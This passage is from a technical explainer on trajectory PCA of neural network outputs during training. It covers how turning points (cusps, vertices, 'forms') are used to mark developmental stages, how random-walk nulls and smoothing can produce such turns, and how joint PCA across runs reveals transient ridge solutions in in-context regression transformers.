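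The number of inputs seems to matter less than the kind, at least for simple tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* used 512 prompts, but its curves were already fairly stable with 16. It also recorded the model's prediction at every position in the prompt, not just the last. Different regression methods give nearly the same answer once a prompt contains many examples, so the early predictions are more useful for distinguishing those methods.

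The next choice is which outputs to record. At each position, a language model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. The small language model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so recording every logit at 10,000 positions would give 50 million numbers per checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues instead recorded one logit for each of 10,000 tokens, each from a different sequence and position.

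For the token that actually comes next, the logit and the loss are related by

loss = −(logit of that token) + log Σ exp(logits),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising every logit by 1 leaves the loss and all the probabilities unchanged, but it moves the model's point if the coordinates are logits. A trajectory built from logits can therefore contain movement that makes no difference to the predictions. Losses avoid this problem but discard other information. In the two-input example, an answer of −0.8 on the second input has the same squared error as 0.8, so a path built from errors could not distinguish them. Similarly, a language model can replace one wrong guess with another while its loss on the token stays the same.

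For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues recorded the complete output on 1,024 prompts, which is 80 numbers per prompt, or 81,920 in total. Only 8 of the 80 are predictions the model was trained to make. The other 72 are by-products of the network's design and receive no training signal. They may still reflect internal changes, but a component that loads mainly on them may be unrelated to how well the model performs its task. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* kept only the predictions.

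Checkpoint spacing also matters, because PCA gives each checkpoint equal weight. With evenly spaced checkpoints, most of the points come from the long, slow part of training. Logarithmic spacing puts more of them in the first few thousand steps. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* tried both spacings and a combined set of 2,203 checkpoints. The logarithmic and combined sets gave similar curves, but the evenly spaced set gave noticeably different ones. The paper suggests that this is because different kinds of variation dominate over linear time. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues used 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, compared with 190 for the LLC.

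A turning point can also appear in the wrong place when checkpoints are sparse. Without the third checkpoint in the example, the second score would peak at the second checkpoint. A gradual bend can look like a sharp corner when only a few checkpoints fall near it.

Finally, researchers smooth the path, because measuring how sharply it bends requires second derivatives, and taking derivatives magnifies noise. Hoogland and colleagues replaced each score with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve. They widened the curve as training went on, roughly tripling its width by step 30,000 for the language model. A wider curve removes more noise but also rounds off corners, so the kind of bend that appears in the plot depends partly on the amount of smoothing.

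### Corners and circles

After smoothing, a plot of two PC scores against each other is a curve γ(t) = (x(t), y(t)) in the plane. Hoogland and colleagues look for two features in this curve.

One is a cusp, which they define as a point t₀ where the first and second derivatives are both zero:

γ′(t₀) = γ″(t₀) = 0.

A moving point can turn a corner smoothly if it slows to a stop there. For example, the curve (t³, |t|³) comes in along one diagonal, stops at the origin and leaves along the other, making a right-angled turn. Nobody can confirm from a finite set of checkpoints that a derivative is exactly zero, so the researchers look for abrupt changes in direction.

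The other feature is a vertex, a point near which the curve follows a circle unusually closely. At any ordinary point on a bending curve, one circle fits best. This is the osculating circle, and its radius is the inverse of the curvature, so sharper bends have smaller circles. With D = x′y″ − y′x″, its radius and centre are

r = (x′² + y′²)^(3/2) / |D|,

c = (x − y′(x′² + y′²)/D, y + x′(x′² + y′²)/D).

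In the two-input example, the circle through the second, third and fourth checkpoints is a rough substitute. Its centre is about (1.39, 0.41) in the original output coordinates, and its radius is about 0.41.

The derivatives of the squared distance ‖γ(t) − Q‖² from the curve to a circle's centre Q measure how well the circle fits the curve at t₀. The contact is of order k if the first k − 1 derivatives are zero at t₀ and the kth is not. A circle that merely crosses the curve has contact of order one, a tangent circle normally has order two, and the osculating circle normally has order three. A vertex is a point where the osculating circle has contact of order four or more, so the curve's distance to the centre stays almost constant for longer than usual.

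The parabola (t, 1 − t²) has a vertex at its top, t = 0. The formulas above give a circle with centre (0, 1/2) and radius 1/2, and the squared distance from that centre is

t² + (1/2 − t²)² = 1/4 + t⁴.

The t² terms cancel, so the first three derivatives of the squared distance are zero at t = 0. At t = 0.1, the squared distance has changed by 0.0001. The squared distance from (0, 0), the centre of a larger circle that also touches the top of the parabola, has changed by about 0.01, or about a hundred times as much.

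As t varies, the centre of the osculating circle traces out a second curve, the evolute. For the parabola, it is

(−4t³, 1/2 − 3t²),

which rises to a sharp point at (0, 1/2) and then falls away on the other side. Sharp points in the evolute mark vertices of the original curve, and they are easier to spot than the vertices themselves. When researchers draw all the osculating circles on one plot, a vertex also shows up as a dark ring, because many neighbouring circles nearly coincide.

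The sharp point in this evolute is a cusp in the usual textbook sense, where only the first derivative has to be zero. Such a cusp can be seen as a vertex whose circle has shrunk to a point. For the standard example, (t², t³), the squared distance from the tip is t⁴ + t⁶, whose first three derivatives are also zero at the tip, so cusps and vertices can belong to the same larger feature.

### Forms

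Any curve drawn from noisy data will have bends, so Hoogland and colleagues disregard a cusp or vertex that appears in only one plot. Each plot shows one pair of leading components, so three components give three plots. A form consists of a step t₀ and a point Q in the space of the leading components. In every plot, Q must appear either as a cusp at t₀ or as the centre of the osculating circle at a vertex at t₀.

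If all the plots agree, the trajectory has contact of order four with a sphere around Q. In each plot, the sum of two squared coordinate differences is flat up to the third derivative. Adding these sums over all the plots counts each of the v coordinates v − 1 times, which gives (v − 1)‖γ(t) − Q‖², so the full squared distance is also flat up to the third derivative.

Q is a list of outputs, one for each recorded coordinate, so researchers can inspect it as they would a model's outputs and see which tokens have high scores. The network may never produce these outputs, because the trajectory can bend around Q without passing through it.

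The definition also connects forms to turning points in the individual scores. Write γₖ for the k-th score and qₖ for the matching coordinate of Q. With three components, subtracting the condition for one pair from the condition for all three leaves a condition on a single score:

(γₖ(t₀) − qₖ) γₖ′(t₀) = 0.

Each score must either equal the form's coordinate at t₀ or have zero slope there. Hoogland and colleagues use this condition to check the forms they find.

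Taken exactly, the definition demands even more. The second derivative of the same squared difference must also be zero, so

γₖ′(t₀)² + (γₖ(t₀) − qₖ) γₖ″(t₀) = 0.

If a score equals the form's coordinate, this equation requires the score's slope to be zero. Every leading score therefore has zero slope at an exact form, so the plotted trajectory must halt momentarily there, although the network could still be changing in the directions that PCA left out. Even a point moving steadily around a circle in the plane of the first two components does not produce an exact form. It stays at a constant distance from the centre in that plane, but moves back and forth along a line in the other two plots. Hoogland and colleagues report that their trajectories do not halt in this way, even though some of the two-dimensional plots have cusps. The forms they identify in real runs are therefore approximate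 matches, and someone has to decide how close a match must be to count.

### A shortcut that runs out

In some simple networks, training slows near critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. A halt in the trajectory would mark a boundary between stages in these networks. Language models do not come near such points, so Hoogland and colleagues propose a toy model in which learning stalls on some inputs while continuing on the rest.

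Suppose the loss is the squared error over a set of inputs, and f* gives the right answers. On a subset J of the inputs there is a heuristic h, an imperfect set of answers that the network can reach easily. Writing f_w for the network's outputs, "easily" means

|⟨h − f_w, ∇f_w⟩_J| ≫ |⟨f* − h, ∇f_w⟩_J|,

where ∇f_w describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights and ⟨ , ⟩_J adds up products over the inputs in J. In words, adjusting the weights closes the gap between the network and the heuristic much faster than it closes the gap between the heuristic and the truth.

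The gradient of the loss then splits approximately into two parts:

∇L ≈ ∇(E + S), with E = ‖f_w − h‖² on J and S = ‖f_w − f*‖² on the other inputs.

The network behaves as though the heuristic were the right answer on J. If it learns the heuristic quickly and everything else slowly, E reaches its minimum while S is still falling. At that point the network is as close to the heuristic on J as it will get, even though the total loss is still falling and the weights never come near a critical point.

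For example, two inputs in J might have correct answers 1.2 and 0.8, and the network might be able to raise both outputs together much faster than it can separate them. Starting from (0, 0), the outputs would move quickly to about (1, 1), where both equal the average correct answer, and then drift slowly towards (1.2, 0.8). Their squared distance from the heuristic (1, 1) would fall from 2 to almost 0 and then climb to 0.08. Their squared error would fall from 2.08 to about 0.08 and then to 0, without rising at any point.

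To turn this minimum into a form, Hoogland and colleagues must assume that the first three derivatives of E over time are all zero, as they are for t⁴ at t = 0. The average-answer example violates this assumption because its minimum has the ordinary t² shape. The approximation also fails once no small change to the weights can bring the network closer to the heuristic, because the left-hand side of the inequality is then zero. The omitted term, which pulls the network from the heuristic towards the truth, is no longer negligible at that point.

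Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis is that, at a stage boundary, parts of the model are at critical points for parts of the data. They gave similar reasoning for why LLC estimates might be meaningful in the middle of training. Researchers with a candidate form can test the hypothesis without smoothing by plotting the form's squared distance from every checkpoint and seeing whether the bottom of the curve is flatter than that of an ordinary minimum.

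## Turning points in the first experiments and whether they are real

In the February 2024 version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues reported six forms, two in the language model and four in the regression model. They set the stage boundaries using the LLC curve and treated a form near a boundary as supporting evidence for it. The strength of this evidence depends on how close the form is to the boundary and how often a trajectory without stages would turn in a similar way.

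### What the forms contain

The language model's forms are at steps 7,000 and 17,700. To interpret them, Hoogland and colleagues looked at where in the text each form's output values were highest and lowest. In the form at step 7,000, the high values are mostly where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word. The low values are mostly where the next token continues the current word, as in the middle of "plaintiff" or "portrait", or adds punctuation. The researchers interpret this pattern as a rough rule that favours short words.

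This reading may have little to do with step 7,000. The form's coordinates along the three leading components are (99, −5, 14), so the first component supplies about 98% of its squared length. That component describes the largest change over the whole run, and any form with a large first coordinate would share its content, including the preference for new words that Hoogland and colleagues point out in both the form and the component.

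The form at step 17,700 has coordinates (−21, 33, 30), so no single component dominates it. Its most extreme values fall disproportionately on induction patterns, which are token pairs that repeat from earlier in the text. In one example, the text mentions "Europa" and reaches "Europ" again 56 tokens later. The second component alone doesn't show the same pattern, and the form comes just after LM4, the stage in which induction heads develop. The induction interpretation is the best supported of the six. The pattern is less clear at the low end, where the first five examples are all repeats of the symbol that replaces unreadable characters.

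For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found forms at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900 but did not interpret them. At step 34,500, the plot of the first two components has a cusp and the other two plots have vertices. The form at step 2,500 has the least support, because Hoogland and colleagues give neither its coordinates nor a curve of the trajectory's distance from it.

### How closely the forms match the LLC boundaries

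Each form has a range of influence, the stretch of training in which the trajectory stays close to a circular orbit around it.

| LLC boundary | Nearby form | Gap in steps | Range of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1–LM2, 900 | None | – | – |
| LM2–LM3, 6,500 | 7,000 | 500 after | 6,500–10,000 |
| LM3–LM4, 8,500 | None | – | – |
| LM4–LM5, 17,000 | 17,700 | 700 after | 17,500–25,000 |
| LR1–LR2, 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 after | 1,800–2,600 |
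| LR2–LR3, 40,000 | 34,500 | 5,500 before | 30,000–40,000 |
| LR3–LR4, 126,000 | 106,100 | 19,900 before | 90,000–125,000 |
| None | 168,900 | 42,900 after LR3–LR4 | 150,000–190,000 |
| LR4–LR5, 320,000 | None | – | – |

In the language model, two turning points match LLC boundaries to within the boundaries' uncertainty of about 1,000 steps. The chance that two steps picked at random from the 50,000 would both fall within 700 steps of one of the four boundaries is only about 1%. However, the model's outputs change fastest early in training, so turning points and boundaries are both likely to be early. If the two steps are picked from the first 20,000, the chance rises to about 8%.

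It is also unclear which boundary the form at 7,000 steps supports. Its range of influence covers all of LM3, including the boundary at 8,500 that supposedly has no form. When Wang and colleagues re-estimated the LLC with a different sampler setting, LM3 ran from 5,500 to 8,000 on some datasets. With those boundaries, the form would be closer to the end of LM3 than to its start.

The matches in the regression model are much looser. Step 2,500 is 2.5 times as far into training as the boundary it is supposed to support. If a factor of 2.5 counts as near, then every step from 16,000 to the end of the run is near some boundary. No theory predicted that the ranges of influence would begin at or just after a boundary, as they do in the language model, or end at or just before one, as they do for the regression model's forms at steps 34,500 and 106,100.

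Hoogland and colleagues took the unmatched form at 168,900 as a hint of a further substage within LR4. They may be right, since they found a candidate boundary at 220,000 when they relaxed the tolerance of their LLC search, although it is farther from the form than the boundary at 126,000 is. But if a form near a boundary counts as support for that boundary, and a form far from every boundary counts as a sign of a new one, no result can count against the method. The tables of forms also cover only one run of each model.

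The forms therefore give modest support to the language model's boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, and very little to the regression model's. The evidence for the stages doesn't depend on the forms, because it also includes separate tests of behaviour and internal structure.

The 2025 version of the paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, no longer uses forms to support the stages. Its method divides training by the LLC alone, and its stage tables omit forms, although the boundaries are unchanged. This omission does not amount to a retraction. However, when discussing other ways of studying loss landscapes, Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on the difficulty of doing so with dimensionality reduction, which contains the main objection to reading stages from turning points.

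### What PCA does to a random walk

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that PCA produces smooth, orderly curves even from a random walk that has no stages. The walk starts at a point and adds n random steps, with no preferred direction.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the steps of a random walk are too. If each step has length 1, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points on the walk is about the number of steps between them. After 1,000 steps, the halfway point is √500 ≈ 22.4 from both the start and the end, while the start and the end are √1,000 ≈ 31.6 apart. These three points form a right-angled triangle with its corner at the halfway point. Any flat picture that keeps these distances must show a path that goes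 out, bends and comes back, even though the walk did nothing different at the halfway point.

In the limit of many steps and many more dimensions, the score on component k is

yₖ(t) ∝ (1/k) cos(πkt/n).

The first score moves steadily from one end of its range to the other. The second reverses direction once, halfway through, and the third reverses twice, at one third and two thirds of the way through. Plotting two of these scores against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions both follow cosines. The first and second components make a parabola, the first and third make an S-shaped curve, and the second and third make a loop that crosses itself once. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found an excellent match to these curves in a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

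They also varied the assumptions. Steps that tend to be larger in some directions give the same curves, provided there are many more directions than steps. Momentum, where each step partly continues the one before, doesn't change the limit. With a constant drift in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the rest behave like those of an ordinary random walk.

Weight trajectories from real training runs can look much like random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps, randomly projected the weights into 30,000 dimensions, and applied PCA. Over windows of 1,500 steps, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except for extra movement along the first component. The resemblance weakened late in training. This result may not carry over to trajectory PCA, which uses the network's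 outputs rather than its weights.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) demonstrates the same effect for several kinds of random process. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn neuroscientists that PCA optimises particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. Hoogland and colleagues accept the point. In an appendix to the 2024 version, they treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis for a training run and say that a turning point alone is not enough evidence of a developmental event.

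The two-input example has the shape that this null hypothesis predicts. Its first score rises throughout, and its second turns at the midpoint, the third of five checkpoints. The reversal in this example is real, because the network's answer on the second input rises and then falls, but the scores alone would not have shown that it was real.

### The variance shares

A random walk also has a characteristic split of variance among its components. Component k accounts for

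6/(π²k²)

of the total, which is 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. To check the formula, start with the eigenvalues that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive, which are approximately n²/(π²k²) for a long walk. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so the eigenvalues add up to n²/6, and dividing by this total gives the formula. The total can also be found directly. The squared distances from the start add up to about n²/2, and measuring from the walk's mean instead removes n²/3. One intermediate step in the paper divides by n(n+1)/2, which is the total before subtracting the mean, but the authors then require the shares to add up to 1, and this corrects the result.

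| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, mean subtracted | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |
| Random walk, measured from its start | 81% | 9% | 3% |

Neither paper makes this comparison between the formula from one and the variance shares from the other. Hoogland and colleagues use the 61% figure elsewhere in the 2024 version to argue that the language model's position vectors are not arranged like a random walk, since the first component of those vectors accounted for 94.2% of the variance. They don't apply the figure to the training trajectory, where the shares are very close to those of a random walk.

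The last row shows why centring matters. The 2024 version writes the covariance matrix as AAᵀ, where A holds the outputs at each checkpoint, and doesn't mention subtracting the mean. Standard PCA software subtracts it by default, so the first row is probably the right comparison. If the analysis didn't subtract it, the language model is far from the matching random walk, although a network whose outputs don't start at zero would need a different calculation.

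Training could match a random walk perfectly without being random, because the derivation assumes only that the steps have equal length and are at right angles to one another. If a network learned a thousand skills in a fixed order, and each skill changed a different set of outputs by the same amount, its distances, scores and variance shares would be exactly those of the random walk, although every step was meaningful. The close match in the language model is therefore weak evidence about whether training has stages. It does mean that the variance shares and the smooth arcs that go with them are not evidence that something happened at a particular step.

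The regression model fits the random-walk null less well. Its first component is about eight times as large as its second, compared with four times for a random walk. A strong drift could explain that ratio, but the second component accounts for about 23% of the variance left after the first. Under drift, the components after the first would still follow the random-walk pattern, and the second would account for 61% of that variance.

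### Turns that mark the middle of a change

Turning points can also come from a real change that PCA places misleadingly. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes the problem for neurons recorded in different sessions. All of them follow the same signal z(t), but neuron i follows it with a strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ:

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

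PCA can then find a second component that follows the slope z′ of the signal, although there was only one signal.

The same can happen during training. Suppose a model learns a skill that raises half of the recorded outputs around step 9,000 and the other half around step 10,000. One component follows the average, which rises once. Another follows the difference between the two halves, which starts at zero, peaks at about step 9,500 and returns to zero. The second component's score reverses even though no output falls. The turning point comes from real learning, but it marks the middle of a change, so treating it as a boundary would split one stage into two.

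### The replies to the objection

Hoogland and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that their forms are more than the turns a random walk would produce. All four can be tested against the idealised random walk.

The main requirement is that a form must appear in every plot of two leading components at once. A random walk comes close to meeting this requirement at its halfway point. The plot of the first and second scores has a vertex there, and so does the plot of the second and third. The osculating circles at both vertices are centred on the mean of the trajectory, so the two plots also place the form at the same point. In the plot of the first and third scores, though, the path runs straight through the mean with neither a vertex nor a cusp. The requirement therefore rejects the idealised walk, but only because of this one plot. The three plots are also not independent, because they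 share three scores and a turn in any one score appears in two of them.

Another reply is that, at a form, each score must also either have zero slope or equal the form's own coordinate. Hoogland and colleagues checked the scores that were still changing. In the language model, the first score was 109 at step 7,000, and the form's coordinate was 99. At step 17,700, the first score was −31 and the coordinate was −21, while the second score and its coordinate were both 33. These are reasonable matches, but at its halfway point the random walk meets the condition exactly, because its second score has zero slope and the other two equal the coordinates of the mean.

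The walk passes the check because, when one score peaks while another moves steadily, the best-fitting circle has its centre directly above or below the peak. At the peak, the moving score therefore equals the centre's coordinate on that axis, whether or not anything happened in training. The check can reveal a mistake in locating a form, but it can't distinguish a form from an ordinary turn.

The unsmoothed curves of the network's squared distance from each form are better evidence. Hoogland and colleagues report that these have flat bottoms, as the definition requires. A random walk of n unit steps gives a different result. The squared distance from its mean is

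n/12 + (t − n/2)²/n,

an ordinary parabola. A curve like t⁴ near its lowest point would count against this null, and a fitted exponent would make the comparison precise. Hoogland and colleagues rely on the appearance of the plots.

In three dimensions, almost every point on a smooth curve has some sphere that fits this well, because setting the first three derivatives of the squared distance to zero gives three linear equations for the three coordinates of the centre, which usually have a solution. A flat bottom within the leading components is therefore easy to find if one may choose the centre afterwards. The published curves use distance in the full function space, which is a stricter test because the distance must stay flat when the remaining components, with 22% of the variance, are included.

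The other complication is that a different random process also keeps a constant distance from a point. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein study a random walk pulled towards a minimum, where each step removes a fraction α of the distance to the minimum before adding noise. In many dimensions, this walk stays about 1/√(α(2 − α)) typical steps from the minimum and moves around it indefinitely. With α = 0.01, that distance is about 7 steps, and a walk that begins at the minimum reaches it after about 50 steps. A walk that begins far away approaches the same distance, so its distance curve also flattens. Unlike the curve for a form, it doesn't rise again unless the minimum moves.

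The last reply is that the scores resemble cosines only during certain parts of training. Hoogland and colleagues plotted them beside the scores of a simulated random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and many of the leading scores matched for only part of the run. But the simulated walk took equal steps, while a network's outputs usually change quickly at first and slowly later. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps closely resembles their models' whole training trajectory. Shrinking steps move the turns closer to the start, so early or unevenly spaced turning points don't rule out a random walk.

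The order of the turns may be more informative than any of these replies. With unequal steps, the scores are no longer exact cosines, but a long, high-dimensional walk still has the same pattern of turns. The first score never turns, the second turns once, and the third turns once before the second score's turn and once after it, so no two turns happen at the same step.

The reported forms depart from this pattern. In the language model, the second and third scores both have turning points near step 7,000. In the regression model, two scores have turning points near each of steps 34,500 and 168,900, and one of the two is the first score, which has no turning points in a random walk. These coincidences are the best evidence that the forms reflect something about training, but they are not conclusive. Hoogland and colleagues report only that the turning points are near the forms, and a score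 that levels off as training slows can look like one about to turn. The form at step 17,700 has the most convincing interpretation, but only the third score has a turning point near it.

### Smoothing and checkpoint spacing

All six forms come from smoothed curves. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed with a bell curve whose standard deviation grew from 15 during LR1 to 60 halfway through LR2. They don't give the unit, but it is probably checkpoints, because checkpoints are 100 steps apart and a width of 15 steps would have almost no effect. If so, the width grew from 1,500 to 6,000 steps.

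A smoothing width of 1,500 steps is longer than the whole of LR1 and longer than the 800-step range of influence of the form at step 2,500. That form could easily be a product of the smoothing or of the start of the run, where the average has few earlier neighbours. The gap of 5,500 steps between the form at 34,500 and its boundary is within one smoothing width. The gap of 19,900 steps at 106,100 exceeds one smoothing width, so smoothing alone is unlikely to explain it.

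Hoogland and colleagues argue that smoothing would not create features in all the plots at the same step. This holds for isolated noise in one score, but it is less convincing where the smoothing width changes, because they smooth every score in the same way and the change affects them all at once. Their unsmoothed distance curves avoid part of the problem, although the position of each form still comes from the smoothed trajectory.

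The spacing of checkpoints can change how even a genuine feature looks. When Olsson and colleagues applied the method to larger transformers in 2022, their plot of the first two components had a sharp point. Hoogland and colleagues identify this point with a rounded vertex in their own plot, which is part of the form at step 7,000. They attribute the difference in shape to the small number of checkpoints in the earlier work. The bend is less likely to be an accident of one run because a similar one appears in models of very different sizes. It could still come from a random walk, though, since a random walk's plot would bend whatever the size of the model.

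Logarithmic spacing can also create corners. Checkpoints late in the run are far apart, and the plot joins them with straight lines, which can leave a corner at each end of a wide gap. Dropping every second checkpoint is a quick check. If a corner then moves or changes shape substantially, it was mostly an effect of the spacing.

### Tests for a new turning point

The most direct test is a simulated null matched to the training run. One way to build it is to take the change in outputs between each pair of successive checkpoints, reverse the sign of each change at random and add the changes up again. The simulated run then has large and small changes at the same steps as the real one, but no consistent direction. A second version should keep the overall drift. A researcher can apply the same centring, smoothing and search for forms to several hundred simulations, then count how many contain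 a form as good as the one in the real run.

Protein researchers have a standard check of a similar kind. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, a page in the manual of a widely used simulation package, recommends measuring the cosine content of each component, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the score matches the random-walk cosine:

cₖ = (2/T) (∫ cos(πkt/T) yₖ(t) dt)² / ∫ yₖ(t)² dt.

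Here T is the length of the run. Studies such as *Probing the Behaviour of Cas1-Cas2 upon Protospacer Binding in CRISPR-Cas Systems* use cosine content to assess how robust their components are. *Decipher the Mechanisms of Protein Conformational Changes Induced by Nucleotide Binding* warns that components with a cosine content near 1 can create false basins in an energy map, which look like stable protein shapes but come only from the cosine. The study restricted its analysis to angles that had been sampled well enough, and the first two components then had cosine contents of 0.11 and 0.16.

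A component with a high cosine content can still be meaningful. In the two-input example, the reversal is real even though the two scores have cosine contents of about 0.85 and 0.87. The Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry says that a high value in a protein simulation shows that the motion has not yet converged, and that the direction may still matter. Researchers can often run a protein simulation for longer until it converges, but a training run passes through each stage once, so they have to compare separate training runs instead.

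Finding turning points at the same training step with five random seeds is not enough to show that they are real. A high-dimensional random walk gives nearly the same curves every time, so random walks with the same schedule of step sizes would also turn at the same step. Because the inputs are the same in every run, researchers can also check whether the forms from different seeds give high values to the same tokens. They need this check because unrelated random walks would not agree on the tokens.

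Repeating the analysis on a shortened run requires no further training, only leaving out the later checkpoints. If the steps have constant size, a random walk of 50,000 steps has its second-score turn at step 25,000, and analysing only the first half moves the turn to step 12,500. A turn that reflects an event at step 7,000 should stay roughly where it is when the run is shortened.

Repeating the analysis on other inputs can test the interpretation. If the form is a general feature of the run, it should also appear with a fresh random sample of tokens. A more specific test for the form at 17,700 would use text without induction patterns. On that text, the form should weaken or disappear if it is about induction, but remain if it is an effect of the overall path.

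Finally, the turning point should be checked against an independent measure, preferably one that identifies what changed. For induction, this could be a head's attention to the token after an earlier match, or the loss on repeated phrases. The LLC is less specific, but researchers can use it without guessing what changed. Before looking at the trajectory, they should choose the measure and decide how close in training time its change must be to the turning point, so that they cannot later explain a mismatch as a new substage.

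## Comparing many training runs in one set of principal components

The PC scores of two training runs can't be compared if PCA is fitted to each run separately. The second component of one run may describe a different change from the second component of the other, and the sign of each is arbitrary. Joint trajectory PCA solves this by pooling the outputs of all the runs and computing one set of components. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied it to 24 transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and showed that some models approached one solution, then moved away from it toward another.

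### Stacking the runs

All the runs must receive the same inputs. Each checkpoint of each run gives one row of outputs, and the rows from every run go into a single matrix. The remaining steps are the same as for one run. The score of run r at checkpoint t on component k is

yₖ(r, t) = uₖ · (f_{r,t} − f̄),

where the component uₖ and the mean f̄ are now shared by all the runs.

A known solution can be plotted on the same axes. If an exact formula gives the outputs g on these inputs, its score on component k is uₖ · (g − f̄). Carroll and colleagues added such reference points only after computing the components, so the points did not affect the axes.

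Weights would not work for comparing many runs in one set of principal components, because models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, and swapping two hidden units changes a model's weights but not its outputs. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) had to plot each Pythia model's weight trajectory separately, and they warn that the relative positions of those plots mean nothing.

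All the variance in a single run comes from change over time, but pooling runs adds variance from differences between them. A large component of the pooled matrix may therefore mostly separate the runs by where they finish.

### The regression task and its two solutions

The models learned the same kind of in-context regression as Hoogland and colleagues' model. Each sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is t · x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The hidden vector t is called the task. Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks at random and built the training sequences from them. They trained one model for each of 23 values of M from 1 to 32,768, and one (M = ∞) that was trained on a new task in every sequence.

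A model can solve this problem in two ways. Ridge regression estimates the task from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, Y lists their y values and I is the identity matrix. It works equally well on tasks that never appeared in training. The other solution, the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE), requires the model to memorise the M tasks. It averages them, giving task tₘ the weight

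exp{ −Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² },

so the tasks that fit the examples best count most.

For example, suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.6. Ridge estimates 0.6/1.125, or about 0.53. The memorising estimator weights task 1 about 15,000 times as heavily as task −1, so it estimates 1.00. If the sequence came from task 1 and noise lowered y, the memorising estimator is closer. If it came from a new task, t = 0.6, ridge is closer and will improve with more examples, while the memorising estimator will stay near 1.

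For any finite M, the memorising estimator has the lowest possible expected error on the training distribution. A model that converges to ridge could therefore lower its training loss further, but the possible gain shrinks as M grows because the two estimators' predictions become more similar.

The sets of tasks are nested, so the first task belongs to all of them. Carroll and colleagues could therefore compare every model on the same 512 sequences from that task without giving any of them unfamiliar data. Each model makes 16 predictions per sequence, which gives 8,192 outputs. The transformers had two layers and 2.65 million weights, started from the same initialization, and trained for 150,000 steps. With 2,203 checkpoints per run, the pooled matrix has 52,872 rows.

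### Paths that bend towards ridge

The first component tracks the loss on the shared task. The second tracks the difference between ridge and the memorising estimator, although PCA used no information about either. With very few training tasks, the models go straight to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, the path bends towards ridge, then turns away and ends at the memorising solution. Carroll and colleagues call this detour transient ridge. The models with 182 and 256 tasks finish between the two solutions, and those with 362 or more go to ridge and stay there.

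To determine when the turn occurred, Carroll and colleagues measured each model's loss on sequences built from new tasks. They defined the critical time as the step at which this out-of-distribution loss was lowest.

| Training tasks M | Critical time (steps) | Solution at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 46 | 3,300 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
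| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

The critical time rises with M over the range where the detour occurs. It grows by only 28% from M = 16 to M = 46, then almost triples by M = 64. All 24 runs used one random seed, so the study can't show how much of this jump is due to chance.

Step count is also an uneven measure of training here, because the learning rate rose linearly from zero over the first 50,000 steps. The turns for M = 16 to 128 all occurred during this rise. From M = 16 to M = 128, the critical time grows by a factor of 5.7, but the learning rate summed over all steps up to that time grows by a factor of about 33.

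The two components explain 27.5% of the variance. Three components explained 78% in the single runs of Hoogland and colleagues, but pooling runs lowers the share unless the runs move in the same directions. Twenty-four independent random walks of equal length from a common starting point would have only about 7% of their variance in the top two components. The transformers therefore share much more of their movement than independent walks would, which is unsurprising because they start from identical weights and train on overlapping tasks.

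The design of the experiment also helps explain why the second component separates the two solutions. Twelve of the models finish near the memorising solution and ten near ridge, and this nearly even split creates a lot of variance along the line between them. If most values of M had been large, the same difference might have appeared in a later component. Models that end up memorising pass close to ridge on the way, and this finding is more informative because the choice of M did not guarantee it.

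### Why the turns are credible

The leading components of a random walk also turn, so Carroll and colleagues say that the bends are not necessarily meaningful by themselves. They trust these bends because the out-of-distribution loss reaches its minimum when the second score turns. This is a good check because the scores come from sequences built on the shared training task and the loss from sequences built on new tasks. If the second score turned only because of the geometry of PCA, there would be no reason for the model to start getting worse on new tasks at the same step.

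The variation across runs is further evidence. Random walks with the same step-size schedule would all turn at about the same time, but the transformers turn at training steps that depend on M, and those trained on many tasks don't turn back at all.

The plane captures 27.5% of the variance, so a path could look close to ridge in the plane while being far from it in other dimensions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured each model's distance from both solutions using all 8,192 outputs. They used these distances to identify which models were close to ridge at their critical times and which solution each model approximated at the end of training.

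### Inputs and checkpoint spacing

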